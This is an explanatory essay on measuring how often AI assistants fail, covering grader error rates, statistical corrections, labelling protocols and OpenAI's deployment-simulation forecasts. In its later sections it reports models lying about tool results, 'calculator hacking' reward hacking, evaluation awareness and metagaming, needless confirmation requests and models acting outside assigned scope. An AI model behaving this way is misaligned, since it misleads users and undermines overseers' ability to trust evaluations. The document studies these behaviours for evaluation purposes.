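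Approval can be just as misleading. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) tested customer-service agents at Amazon on the retail and airline tasks of τ²-bench, with a language model playing the customer. Three people rated 150 transcripts without knowing whether the agent had completed the task. They rated 40 conversations as satisfactory, but the agent had failed in 23 of these (57.5%). The failure rate across all 150 was 57.3%, so a good rating was almost no evidence of success. The sample of 40 is small, and a real customer might notice problems that an outside rater can't. But a customer who clicks thumbs-up straight after the false refund message doesn't yet know that the refund won't arrive.

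*Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026) reports a similar result for safety advice. Participants' ratings of their confidence in the advice and how hard it would be to follow did not differ significantly between answers that experts considered perfect and imperfect.

A complaint is still useful evidence if someone checks it. The labelling guidelines in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) separate feedback about factual errors, faulty logic or safety from personal preferences, such as a wish for bullet points. *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a "Signal-or-Noise Dilemma", in which a model can't reliably tell whether feedback that differs greatly from what it would have predicted is a valuable correction or noise. The airline can often find out by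 checking the booking.

### Sources of labels

| Source | What it can see | Typical errors | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | Their own purpose and what happened later, but not the tool calls | They reward agreeable replies, and most say nothing | Almost none |
| Domain experts, such as refund staff | The full trace, the fare rules and the booking, if the airline provides them | They disagree about borderline cases and overlook faults in long transcripts | Highest |
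| Crowd workers | Whatever the labelling form contains | They don't know the airline's rules and may judge tone instead | Moderate |
| Programmatic checks | Databases and tool records | They miss every fault that nobody wrote a check for | Small once written |
| AI graders | Whatever the prompt contains | They raise false alarms and may share the tested model's mistakes | Often a few cents or less |

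Customers often rate very few responses. Users of a chat tool for developers rated only 0.6% of its responses, according to *Reading Between the Lines* (2025). AI labels are cheap enough to cover far more. Kireyev paid about $0.30 per 1,000 conversations to have a model detect refusals, which is an easy task. By comparison, *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) paid its expert annotators $65 per session.

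Crowd workers cost less than experts, but *What About Emotions?* (2025), a study of app reviews, notes that their labels often reach only moderate agreement because the workers are subjective and don't know the field. The airline could reasonably use them to judge whether the assistant was rude, but it needs its own staff to judge refund decisions.

A programmatic check is the best way to decide whether a conversation passed when the outcome is on record. For example, a short script can check every message that promises a refund against the payment database. But a programmatic check can also miss most failures. Bodhwani and colleagues tried a free one that looks only at whether a conversation ran to completion. It caught every conversation that broke off early, but those made up 3.5% of 1,485 failures.

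AI graders do better when they can see what the agent did. Bodhwani and colleagues gave one grader the tool calls and the customer's goal, and told it to put policy and task resolution first. Of the conversations it accepted, 20.0% had failed, compared with 40.2% of all conversations. Another grader saw only the conversation and rated how it felt to the customer, and 32.7% of the conversations it accepted had failed. Because the first grader also had the customer's goal and different instructions, the experiment doesn't show how much the tool calls alone contributed.

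### How well AI graders agree with people

Few published studies seem to compare AI graders with experts on real production failures. The closest ones either use real conversations but label something other than failures, or look for failures in simulated conversations.

For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), two researchers labelled real ChatGPT conversations for features such as topic and the sharing of personal data, and a third settled disagreements. The first two agreed on 83.8% of labels, and GPT-4o matched the final label 76.8% of the time. The subjective categories were hard for both people and models. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 matched the human preference in 68.34% of real votes from Chatbot Arena. Those votes came from ordinary users, so a mismatch isn't necessarily the model's error.

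Average agreement can hide a serious weakness in a model's labelling. In *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), a study of conversations with AI companions, two of the researchers labelled 300 exchanges and agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.66. Gemini-3-Flash agreed with one of them at 0.70 and the other at 0.59, so it looked about as reliable as a person. But it found only 31% to 46% of the replies in which the researchers thought the chatbot was agreeing with a user's belief.

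A grader can also rank replies in much the same order as experts but set a different pass mark. In *Mind Companion* (2026), an AI judge's scores for a therapy chatbot correlated strongly with those of 11 mental health professionals (0.72 to 0.86), but the scores differed. The comparison covered only 10 pairs of responses.

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) is the most detailed study of missed failures. It compares a full human review of test conversations with the automated quality check for an ordering assistant that the researchers' company runs for food and drink brands. In one batch of 100 conversations, reviewers confirmed 23 defects and the automated check flagged none. The AI judge behind the check had detected many such problems. In a later set of 220 conversations, it wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125, and 114 of those concerned the shopping cart or the confirmation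 of an order. But its scoring form had only three categories (intent, brand voice and personalisation), so it filed 113 of the 114 under brand voice. The check that could block a release did not use those scores.

The conversations came from a program that deliberately generated many difficult cases, so the share of missed defects would probably be lower in ordinary traffic. The lesson about categories should apply more widely, because a better model wouldn't have fixed the form.

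### What grader errors do to a failure rate

Sensitivity, specificity and precision describe a grader's errors more usefully than overall agreement. Sensitivity is the share of real failures that the grader marks as failures. Specificity is the share of sound conversations that it passes. Precision is the share of the failures it marks that are real.

Suppose the airline's AI grader has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, and it grades all 1,000,000 conversations in a month when the true failure rate is 0.69%.

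| | Marked as failures | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 6,210 | 690 | 6,900 |
| Sound conversations | 9,931 | 983,169 | 993,100 |
| Total | 16,141 | 983,859 | 1,000,000 |

The grader marks 1.61% of conversations as failures, more than twice the true rate. Of the 16,141 conversations it marks, 6,210 are real failures, a precision of about 38%. Its overall accuracy is 98.9%, lower than the 99.3% it would get by passing every conversation.

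If the airline knows the sensitivity and specificity, it can work backwards to the true rate. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the method in 1978 for medical screening tests, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapted it to AI graders. Let θ be the true failure rate, p the share of conversations marked as failures, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. The marks consist of correctly identified failures and false alarms:

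p = Se × θ + (1 − Sp) × (1 − θ)

Collecting the terms with θ gives:

p = (1 − Sp) + θ × (Se + Sp − 1)

Solving for θ gives the Rogan-Gladen correction:

θ = (p − (1 − Sp)) / (Se + Sp − 1)

For the airline, this is (0.016141 − 0.01)/0.89 = 0.0069, or 0.69%. The correction requires Se + Sp to be greater than 1, so the grader has to do better than guessing.

In practice the airline has to estimate both error rates from conversations that people have also labelled, and small mistakes in the specificity estimate change the result a lot. With the same 1.61% of conversations marked, an assumed specificity of 99.5% gives a corrected rate of 1.24%, while 98.5% gives 0.13% and 98% gives a negative rate. Sensitivity matters far less, and assuming 80% rather than 90% only raises the corrected rate from 0.69% to 0.78%. Specificity matters more because there are 144 sound conversations for every failure,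 so a tiny change in the false alarm rate adds or removes thousands of marks.

Lee and colleagues give a formula for the variance of the corrected rate, which is approximately:

[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁ ] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

Here n is the number of conversations the AI grades, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of sound and failed conversations that people labelled. When θ is 0.69%, the specificity term is multiplied by about 0.99 and the sensitivity term by about 0.00005. Suppose the AI grades 100,000 conversations and people label a uniform sample of 2,000 that contains 14 failures. The standard error is then about 0.26 percentage points, and 91% of the variance comes from uncertainty about specificity.

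This is worse than ignoring the AI grader, because the 2,000 human labels alone give a standard error of 0.19 points. With 90% sensitivity, the grader would need a specificity of about 99.5% for the corrected estimate to match that. Lee and colleagues found the same problem on Chatbot Arena, where none of the seven AI judges they tried would have improved on human labels alone. On the AlpacaEval benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini would have.

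Published uses of the correction show how it fails. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured a classifier's specificity as 91 out of 94, or 96.8%, and therefore set any corrected rate to zero when the classifier marked fewer than 3.2% of cases. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), specificity for one catalogue was estimated from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. The extreme case is the ordering assistant's check, which never marked anything. Zhang and colleagues point out that no correction can recover a failure rate from such a grader.

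### Combining AI and human labels

Prediction-powered inference makes better use of the same human labels. It starts from the failure rate that people found in their sample, then adjusts it according to how the AI grader's marks in that sample compare with its marks elsewhere. For a failure rate, it can be written as follows:

estimate = H + λ × (A − a)

H is the failure rate according to the human labels, a is the share of those same conversations that the AI marks as failures, and A is the share it marks as failures in a much larger set of conversations. λ sets how much the AI's marks count, and when λ = 0, only the human labels count.

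Suppose people find 14 failures among 2,000 conversations (0.70%). The AI marks 36 of the same 2,000 as failures (1.80%), but only 1.61% of 100,000 others. The sample probably has a slightly higher failure rate than the traffic overall, so the estimate should come down. With λ = 0.38, it becomes 0.70% + 0.38 × (1.61% − 1.80%), or 0.63%.

The AI's bias cancels because it affects A and a equally. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the AI labels are biased. λ affects only the precision, but that can matter a good deal. The table compares the methods for the airline's grader, each with 2,000 human labels, plus 100,000 AI labels if the method uses them.

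| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0.19 percentage points |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 0.26 |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | 0.23 |
| Prediction-powered inference, best λ (about 0.38) | 0.15 |

With the best λ, 2,000 human labels give the airline the precision of about 3,000. That helps, but the airline still needs human reviewers. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) confirms that there would be no gain if the AI's marks had nothing to do with real failures. The airline would also have to estimate λ from its own data, and 14 failures are too few to do that well.

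The method assumes that the human-labelled conversations represent the traffic, either directly or after weighting. Suppose people label only conversations flagged by tool errors or complaints, and 10% of those conversations are failures. The AI grader would mark 9.9% of them as failures, and the formula with λ = 1 would give 10% + (1.61% − 9.9%), or 1.71%. The Rogan-Gladen correction would still return 0.69%, because it depends only on the grader's error rates. Lee and colleagues showed this advantage in simulations where the human-labelled set had a different pass rate from the test set. But they assumed that the grader errs equally often in both sets, which is doubtful for the airline, since a conversation with a failed tool call is probably harder to grade.

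Most prediction-powered methods also assume that people choose which conversations to label without regard to earlier results, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), though newer versions relax this assumption. A reviewer who finds two voucher failures and then looks for more conversations about vouchers violates this assumption.

### Standards that change, and cases without one answer

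All these calculations treat the human labels as correct, but people change their standards as they read. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) calls this criteria drift. People need criteria to grade outputs, but grading also helps them work out their criteria. Some criteria depend on the particular outputs people see, so they can't write them all down beforehand.

A reviewer at the airline might initially pass the reply "your refund is being processed". After reading thirty angry follow-up messages, the reviewer realises that customers take this to mean the money has been sent, and starts to fail it. Unless someone regrades the earlier conversations, the failure rate will appear to rise even though the assistant hasn't changed.

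Practical guidance now treats this as normal. Langfuse's *Error analysis*, a guide from a monitoring software vendor, tells developers to read traces and write free-form notes before they define any failure categories, and to revise the categories each time they repeat the process. This is sensible for finding failures, but to measure them the airline needs to hold the criteria fixed or relabel the old conversations whenever the criteria change.

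Graders will still disagree sometimes, even with good criteria. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, three clinicians independently made 450 judgements each about the same chatbot conversations. They all agreed on 74.7% and split two to one on nearly all the rest. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) argues that when experts reasonably disagree, their labels shouldn't be treated as the only correct answers for scoring an AI grader. It is fairer to check whether the AI agrees with the experts about as well as they agree with each other.

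Discussion raises agreement between annotators, but it doesn't always settle which label is right. In *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026), three annotators rated 43 suggested improvements to websites. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.38 when they worked alone and 0.72 after a debate in which they changed nine labels. Some of those changes presumably corrected oversights, but others may have been concessions to a more confident colleague.

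An ambiguous case often points to a gap in the airline's rules. If two refund specialists disagree about whether the assistant should have offered a voucher, the policy may not cover the situation. The case shouldn't become a regression test until someone decides what the policy is. When the airline estimates the failure rate, it can report a range. With 14 clear failures and 6 disputed ones among 2,000 conversations, the range is 0.7% to 1.0%.

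### When the grader shares the model's mistakes

An AI grader built on the same model as the assistant may get the same fare rule wrong. If it does, it will pass the assistant's error no matter how many times it runs.

Using several models as graders may not help much. Bodhwani and colleagues had four models from Anthropic and OpenAI grade 25 agents. The main grader's ranking correlated at 0.94 with the agents' actual success across the full range of agents, but when two agents had nearly equal success rates, it ranked the worse one higher 31% of the time. Averaging all four graders left that error rate at 31%, because they tended to misrank the same pairs. Claude Opus 4.8 also favoured other Claude models. Relative to GPT-5.5's ratings, its ratings were 0.75 points higher for those models than for other companies' models, on a seven-point scale.

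Newer models generally make better judges, as OpenAI's own comparison suggested, but even a more capable grader can lack the facts it needs. The airline can reduce the errors that the grader shares with the assistant by including the fare rules and the booking record in the grader's prompt, and by using a grader from a different company than the assistant's. It still needs human labels to measure how many shared errors remain.

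The grader's error rates can also change with the model it grades. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that reusing one calibration for several models requires the grader to behave the same way on all of them. Suppose a candidate model fails as often as the current one but writes longer replies, on which the grader's specificity is 98.5% rather than 99%. The grader will mark 2.11% of the candidate's conversations as failures, and the old correction will give an estimated failure rate of 1.25%, so the candidate will wrongly appear to fail almost twice as often as the current model.

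### A labelling protocol

Before labelling begins, two people who know the airline's policies should read perhaps a hundred conversations and write down the criteria, with examples of passes, failures and borderline cases. Much of the criteria drift then happens before it can affect the measurements. The form also needs an "other" category and a space for notes, so that labellers can record unanticipated kinds of failure, and someone has to read those notes.

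Labellers shouldn't know which signal picked out a conversation, which model wrote the replies or what the AI grader decided. A labeller who knows that the customer complained will look harder for a fault, and one who knows that a reply came from the new model may be kinder to it. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* displayed the AI grader's verdict on its labelling form, and concedes that this pulls labellers towards the verdict. Hiding the signal works only if the batch also contains conversations that no signal picked out.

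The customer's later messages are difficult to handle because they can be both a signal and the only evidence of harm. Labellers can first judge the reply using the booking record and the conversation up to that point, then read what the customer wrote next and revise the label if necessary. The airline should keep both the original and revised labels.

A second person should independently label every conversation, or at least a random sample plus every conversation the first labeller fails. This helps catch oversights, which are common even among careful reviewers. Zhang and colleagues had two annotators label 80 conversations blind. One found 15 defects and the other 9, with 8 in common, and in seven of the eight disagreements one annotator had missed a real defect. Rechecking only the failures would remove false alarms but would not find missed defects. Failures still need rechecking because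 wrongly failing one sound conversation in 500 adds 0.2 percentage points to a true failure rate of 0.69%.

A third person with authority over the policy should then settle the disagreements and record the reasons. This keeps the more persuasive labeller from setting the standard by default, and the written reasons become examples for the next round. The airline should also keep the original labels, because agreement measured after the discussion is weak evidence that the criteria were clear.

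Once an AI grader does most of the grading, people should regularly check a random sample of the conversations it passes. Staff tend to look at the ones it fails, which reveals false alarms but not missed failures. A check of a small sample can still miss many failures. If 500 randomly chosen passes contain no failures, up to 0.6% of all passes could still be failures, by the rule of three. For the airline's month of conversations, that would be about 5,900 missed failures, nearly as many as the 6,210 the grader caught, so its sensitivity could be as low as 51%.

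Every label should include the version of the criteria and of the grader that produced it. For an AI grader, this means the exact model, the prompt, the settings and the records it could see. Providers sometimes update the model behind an unchanged name, and a new grader with 98.5% specificity instead of 99% would raise the reported failure rate from 1.61% to 2.11% even if the assistant had not changed. If the versions are recorded, an engineer can run both graders on the same human-labelled conversations to find out whether the assistant or the grader has changed.

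## Replaying recent traffic to predict a new model's failures

If the airline has a representative sample of last month's conversations and a grader with known error rates, it can measure how often the current assistant fails. It can also have a candidate model answer the same customers and estimate how often that model would fail after release. OpenAI calls this Deployment Simulation. Williams and colleagues described the method in June 2026 and compared its forecasts with the rates OpenAI measured once the models were in use.

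### From old conversations to a forecast

The method works as follows:

1. Draw a uniform sample of prefixes from recent conversations with the current model.
2. Have the candidate write the next reply, in conditions as close to production as possible.
3. Audit the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before, and add any to the list of tracked behaviours.
4. Freeze the grader for each behaviour, including its prompt.
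5. Grade every reply. The share that shows a behaviour is the forecast of its rate after release.
6. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

If the airline's candidate model makes a false refund claim in 30 of 100,000 replays, the forecast is 30 per 100,000. If the same grader then finds 45 per 100,000 after release, the forecast was too low by a factor of 1.5. Keeping the grader unchanged makes the two figures comparable, but both include its mistakes.

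Regression tests give no such forecast and cover only mistakes that earlier assistants made. Suppose the candidate has a new habit of claiming to have emailed the customer. No test built from an old failure would check for this, but it would show up in replays of ordinary conversations if it were common enough.

Simulation needs far more conversations than written tests do, because most replayed conversations are uneventful. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages, and recommends adversarial testing for rarer dangers. But once the replay software exists, a developer can cover more situations by running more replays instead of writing more tests.

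### The releases and the baselines

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four were the "Thinking" versions, which are reasoning models. The researchers used prefixes from each model's conversations to forecast its successor's behaviour, so the four deployments gave three sets of forecasts.

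The forecasts covered 20 behaviours. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as hate, harassment and help with violent crime. Most of the other nine involved misleading the user, for example by inventing the result of a tool call. GPT-5 Thinking graded the final reply in each conversation. For the misleading behaviours, it also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

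The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered a first set before release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered the main forecasts on 20 April 2026, after release but the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

The researchers compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One uses the previous model's rate of each behaviour as the prediction for the new model. The other uses Challenging Prompts, the production prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. OpenAI uses results on these prompts in launch decisions and reports them in its system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models.

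Failure rates on Challenging Prompts are far higher than in ordinary use. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), GPT-5.5 failed 17.8% of the harassment prompts, while the simulation forecast harassment in about 0.056% of its ordinary replies, a rate more than 300 times lower. The prompts could still help compare models if a model that fails more of them also misbehaves more often in ordinary use.

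### Predicting whether a behaviour will become more common

Both methods gave a prediction for nine kinds of disallowed content at each of the three releases, which makes 27 comparisons.

| Actual change in the rate | Comparisons | Simulation right | Challenging Prompts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| By a factor of at least 1.5 | 13 | 12 | 7 |
| Smaller | 14 | 8 | 9 |
| All | 27 | 20 | 16 |

The simulation did much better than the Challenging Prompts on large changes, but neither method did much better than chance on small ones. On the 13 large changes, the methods disagreed five times, and the simulation was right each time. Three of those five concerned extremism. None of the four models had failed a single extremism prompt, so the Challenging Prompts could only predict no change, which counted as wrong. Excluding extremism, the simulation was right on nine of the ten large changes and the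 Challenging Prompts on seven.

The extremism cases still matter because extremist content rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 replies between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and a test that every model passes did not predict the increase.

The 92% figure (12 out of 13) is also hard to apply before a release, because it covers only changes that turned out to be large, and a developer doesn't yet know which those will be. Based on the paper's rounded figures, the simulation predicted a change by a factor of at least 1.5 in 12 of the 27 comparisons. The direction was right in ten of these 12, and seven of the changes were that large. In one of the two mistakes, the simulation predicted that help with violent wrongdoing would fall by more than half with GPT-5.2, but it rose by about a quarter.

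Press coverage can make the result look more general than it is. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* gives the 92% figure in its opening summary but doesn't mention until later that it applies only to large changes. Over all 27 comparisons, the simulation was right 74% of the time.

### Predicting the rates themselves

Forecasting a failure's exact rate is harder than forecasting whether the rate will rise or fall. Forecasting a rise or fall means comparing two simulated rates, so if the simulation halves every rate, the bias cancels, but it remains when the developer compares a simulated rate with a real one.

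Williams and colleagues measure this kind of error by dividing the larger of the forecast and observed rates by the smaller. Across the GPT-5 series, the median error was a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate were 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7 per 100,000. On a logarithmic scale, the forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91.

That correlation is less impressive than it sounds. Some of the 20 behaviours are a hundred times as common as others, so any method that separates the rare ones from the common ones will produce a high correlation. In the published GPT-5.4 figures, the correlation with outcomes is about 0.88 for the simulated forecasts and 0.87 for the previous model's rates. The median error is close to 1.5 for both.

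The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Observed with GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
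| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first registered hypothesis was that the simulation would forecast better than the previous model's rates. To score each forecast, the researchers used the negative log-likelihood, which is high when the forecast made the actual outcome improbable:

score = −[ K × log p + (N − K) × log(1 − p) ] / N

Here p is the forecast rate, N is the number of replies graded after release, and K is the number that showed the behaviour. Lower scores are better.

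The simulation had the better score for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66), so the results did not support the hypothesis. The average depends heavily on common behaviours, so the forecast for fabricated facts, which was wrong by a factor of 2.5, worsened the simulation's average more than the forecast for calculator hacking, which was wrong by a factor of 21. Leaving out fabricated facts would have given the simulation the better average, but leaving out calculator hacking would not.

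The simulation's advantage over the previous rate depended on how much a behaviour changed. The simulation was closer for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 that changed less. The previous rate is an excellent forecast when little changes, but it cannot predict a change. Lying about tools more than tripled with GPT-5.4, and the simulation forecast this almost exactly. OpenAI's summary for general readers gives the comparison for large changes but leaves out the overall one.

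The second hypothesis was that the simulation would forecast rates better than Challenging Prompts. To turn failures on those prompts into a production rate, the researchers fitted a line on logarithmic scales for each category:

log(production rate) = α × log(failure rate on the prompts) + β

This baseline is fragile because they had only three earlier models to estimate α and β from. For instance, GPT-5.4 failed none of the prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, so the line gave a rate of 0.7 per 100,000, while the observed rate was 11.4.

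In the blind analysis, the simulation had the better score in eight of nine categories (p = 0.006). After seeing the outcomes, Williams and colleagues found an error in their baseline calculation. With the error corrected, the simulation was better in six of nine (p = 0.047). That is still below the usual threshold of 0.05, but they no longer consider the result confirmatory, because they changed the analysis after seeing the outcomes.

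They also corrected a typing error in the first comparison, where they had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7. Both corrections counted against their method, and to their credit, they published the figures from before and after. Still, the strongest evidence from the blind study is weaker than it first appeared.

### Calculator hacking

In calculator hacking, a model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched the web. A user may then believe the answer is based on a source when the model only did a calculation. Calculator hacking is a form of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training in a way its developers didn't intend.

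The behaviour appeared with GPT-5.1. It was the only significant new kind of misalignment that OpenAI knew of in ChatGPT traffic over these releases. Williams and colleagues report that their automated audit of a simulated GPT-5.1 deployment would have revealed it before release.

The claim is plausible, but the researchers made it when they already knew the behaviour existed. It also rests on a single, fairly common behaviour. An audit that finds only half of all new behaviours would still have an even chance of finding this one. Williams and colleagues call this limited evidence of the audit's sensitivity.

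One reason for doubt is the GPT-5.4 forecast, which predicted that calculator hacking would fall from 11.0 to 1.7 per 100,000 replies. It rose to 35.2. Had the behaviour been new in GPT-5.4, a simulation of 200,000 replies would have contained three or four examples, fewer than the ten that the researchers assumed their audit needed. The 700,000 real conversations would have contained almost 250. Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large limit how much anyone can rely on the current method.

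### Separating the sources of error

A forecast can fail because the replay differs from the live service, for example in how the browser tool works, or because users send the new model different messages from those they sent the old one. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own production conversations after release, as well as those of GPT-5.2.

| Error | First rate | Second rate |
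|---|---|---|
| Environment | GPT-5.4 replaying its own conversations | GPT-5.4 in real use |
| Changed prefixes | GPT-5.4 replaying GPT-5.2's conversations | GPT-5.4 replaying its own conversations |
| Full forecast | GPT-5.4 replaying GPT-5.2's conversations | GPT-5.4 in real use |

The environment comparison uses the same conversations, so any difference beyond chance must come from the simulation. The prefix comparison changes only the conversations, with the model and the simulation kept the same.

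Suppose the airline's new assistant makes false refund claims at a rate of 40 per 100,000 in real use, 20 when it replays its own conversations and 15 when it replays the old assistant's. The replay environment halves the rate and the old prefixes reduce it by a further quarter, so the forecast is too low by a factor of 2.7. If the old prefixes instead raised the rate from 20 to 30, the two errors would partly cancel and the forecast would be too low by a factor of only 1.3. A forecast can therefore be close to the real rate even when both errors are substantial.

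For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the environment errors arose mainly because they generated the replays with different software than ChatGPT runs on, and say they have since fixed this. That would be good news, because a developer can fix its own software more easily than it can predict how users will change.

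Multiplying the previous model's real rate by the ratio of the two simulated rates doesn't reliably improve the forecast. Across the nine disallowed-content categories with published figures, this adjustment would have improved only four of the GPT-5.4 forecasts, although for harassment it gives about 54 per 100,000, much closer to the observed 63 than the original forecast of 37. The bias evidently differs between models as well as between behaviours, so a single correction can't remove it.

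The prefixes may also matter more in future than they did here. The GPT-5 models followed one another within months and did broadly similar things. If the airline starts letting its assistant rebook flights, last month's conversations will contain few messages that test this ability. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that their results would hold after a sudden change in what a model can do.

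Traffic also changes while a single model is deployed. The typical behaviour varied more over time within one deployment than it did from one model to the next, although the largest changes came with new models. Updates to ChatGPT's standing instructions may explain some of this variation. The researchers sampled prefixes from long periods and now think the most recent conversations might have worked better.

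### One reply at a time

Each replay ends after the candidate model's first reply, so it has the same limits as any test built from a fixed prefix. If GPT-5.4 encouraged a lonely user to rely on it, the simulation would record that reply but wouldn't show whether the model would go further in its next one.

Williams and colleagues report that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the estimates in preliminary experiments, but they give no figures. This may be true on average because the prefixes already include long conversations, so the sample contains late replies as well as early ones. The limit of simulating only one turn should matter most for behaviour that builds up gradually. The forecast for emotional reliance was too low by a factor of three, which would fit this explanation, but the environment or a change in users could also be the cause.

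### Whether models recognise a replay

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with a real user. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that this evaluation awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests. Replaying recent traffic should reduce the problem because real people wrote the messages.

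Williams and colleagues compared real GPT-5.2 conversations, replays of such conversations by the same model, and traditional tests. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 judged whether each record came from production or an evaluation. Other monitors checked the model's chain of thought for "metagaming", which means any reasoning about how others oversee or score it, and for statements that it was being evaluated for alignment.

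| Measure | Real use | Replays | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector calls it an evaluation | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| The model says it is being evaluated for alignment | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% in alignment tests, 0% in others |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76.0% |

The detector relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to write a file called `solution.py`. In the real conversations it mistook for evaluations, users were often testing the model informally or asking for help with schoolwork.

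Some of the traditional figures depend heavily on a few tests. The 26.8% comes from 15 scheming tests, and one of them, about sabotaging a safety evaluation, supplied most of the cases in which the model mentioned being evaluated. In eight of the 15, it never did. The comparison also leaves out Challenging Prompts. OpenAI notes that many of its traditional tests come from production traffic and don't have this problem, so the advantage is only over artificial tests.

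The near-identical detector rates are good evidence that replays don't look like tests, but they don't prove that the model behaves the same way in both settings. A replay, like a simulated tool result, can look real and still mislead the model. The calculator-hacking forecast failed mainly because of the environment, even though the replayed messages were real.

The monitors can also detect awareness only when the model puts it into words. The model did this more often in real use than in replays, in roughly 54 replies versus 21 in a similarly sized set. Both rates are tiny compared with those in alignment tests.

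A result for GPT-5.2 may not hold for its successors, because a more capable model might notice clues that GPT-5.2 missed and keep quiet about them. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that if models often know when someone is auditing them and can hide their misalignment, developers shouldn't expect an alignment assessment to catch them. It suggests measuring how good models are at evading detection, so that developers can judge how much to trust a clean result. Redwood is discussing alignment assessments in general, but for replays its suggestion would mean repeating the detector test with each new model.

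A model's assessment of its surroundings can also be a poor guide to its behaviour. Transformer, a publication that covers AI, reports that GPT-6 Astra often considered that its environment might be simulated during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute also pointed to earlier incidents in which models from other companies wrongly stated that parts of a real environment were simulated, then took actions outside their assigned scope.

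### Forecasts in later system cards

OpenAI has kept publishing simulated forecasts, and its later documents show how hard they are to check. In the April 2026 GPT-5.5 card, it called the method experimental and acknowledged that some estimates had significant biases. It forecast more fabricated facts for GPT-5.5 than for GPT-5.4, but suspected that removing personal details from the conversations was causing false alarms. A grader may well mark a response as fabricated when a placeholder has replaced a name.

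By July, OpenAI had changed its simulation so much that it couldn't fairly compare the GPT-5.5 forecasts with what happened after release. OpenAI admits this in the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and promises to prioritize such checks. GPT-5.5, the first major release after the GPT-5.4 study, therefore lacked the check that makes the forecasts accountable.

The change also makes it misleading to compare the cards. OpenAI found no significant change in harassment between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the next family, when it simulated both with the newer software. But the cards' forecasts for harassment were about 56 per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.5 and 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, an apparent fall of 85%.

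The main improvement in the GPT-5.6 card is that direct comparison, in which both models replay GPT-5.5's conversations in the same environment. This removes much of the shared bias. OpenAI forecast that disallowed sexual content would rise by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and that disallowed mental-health responses would fall by roughly 40%. Among the misleading behaviours, it forecast about 30% fewer false claims of finished work and 10% fewer cases of concealed uncertainty. It found no calculator hacking and no new kind of misalignment.

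OpenAI called a change significant if its p-value was below 0.1, without correcting for testing many behaviours at once. With 20 behaviours, up to about two such results could appear by chance, so the smaller effects need confirmation.

The card also reports how well the simulation reproduces GPT-5.5's own production rates. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misleading behaviour. OpenAI considers the errors for disallowed content mostly consistent with chance, but several of the other errors were too large to attribute to chance. A developer can run this check before release because it needs only the current model. It won't reveal an error that affects only the candidate, such as one caused by using a tool in a new way.

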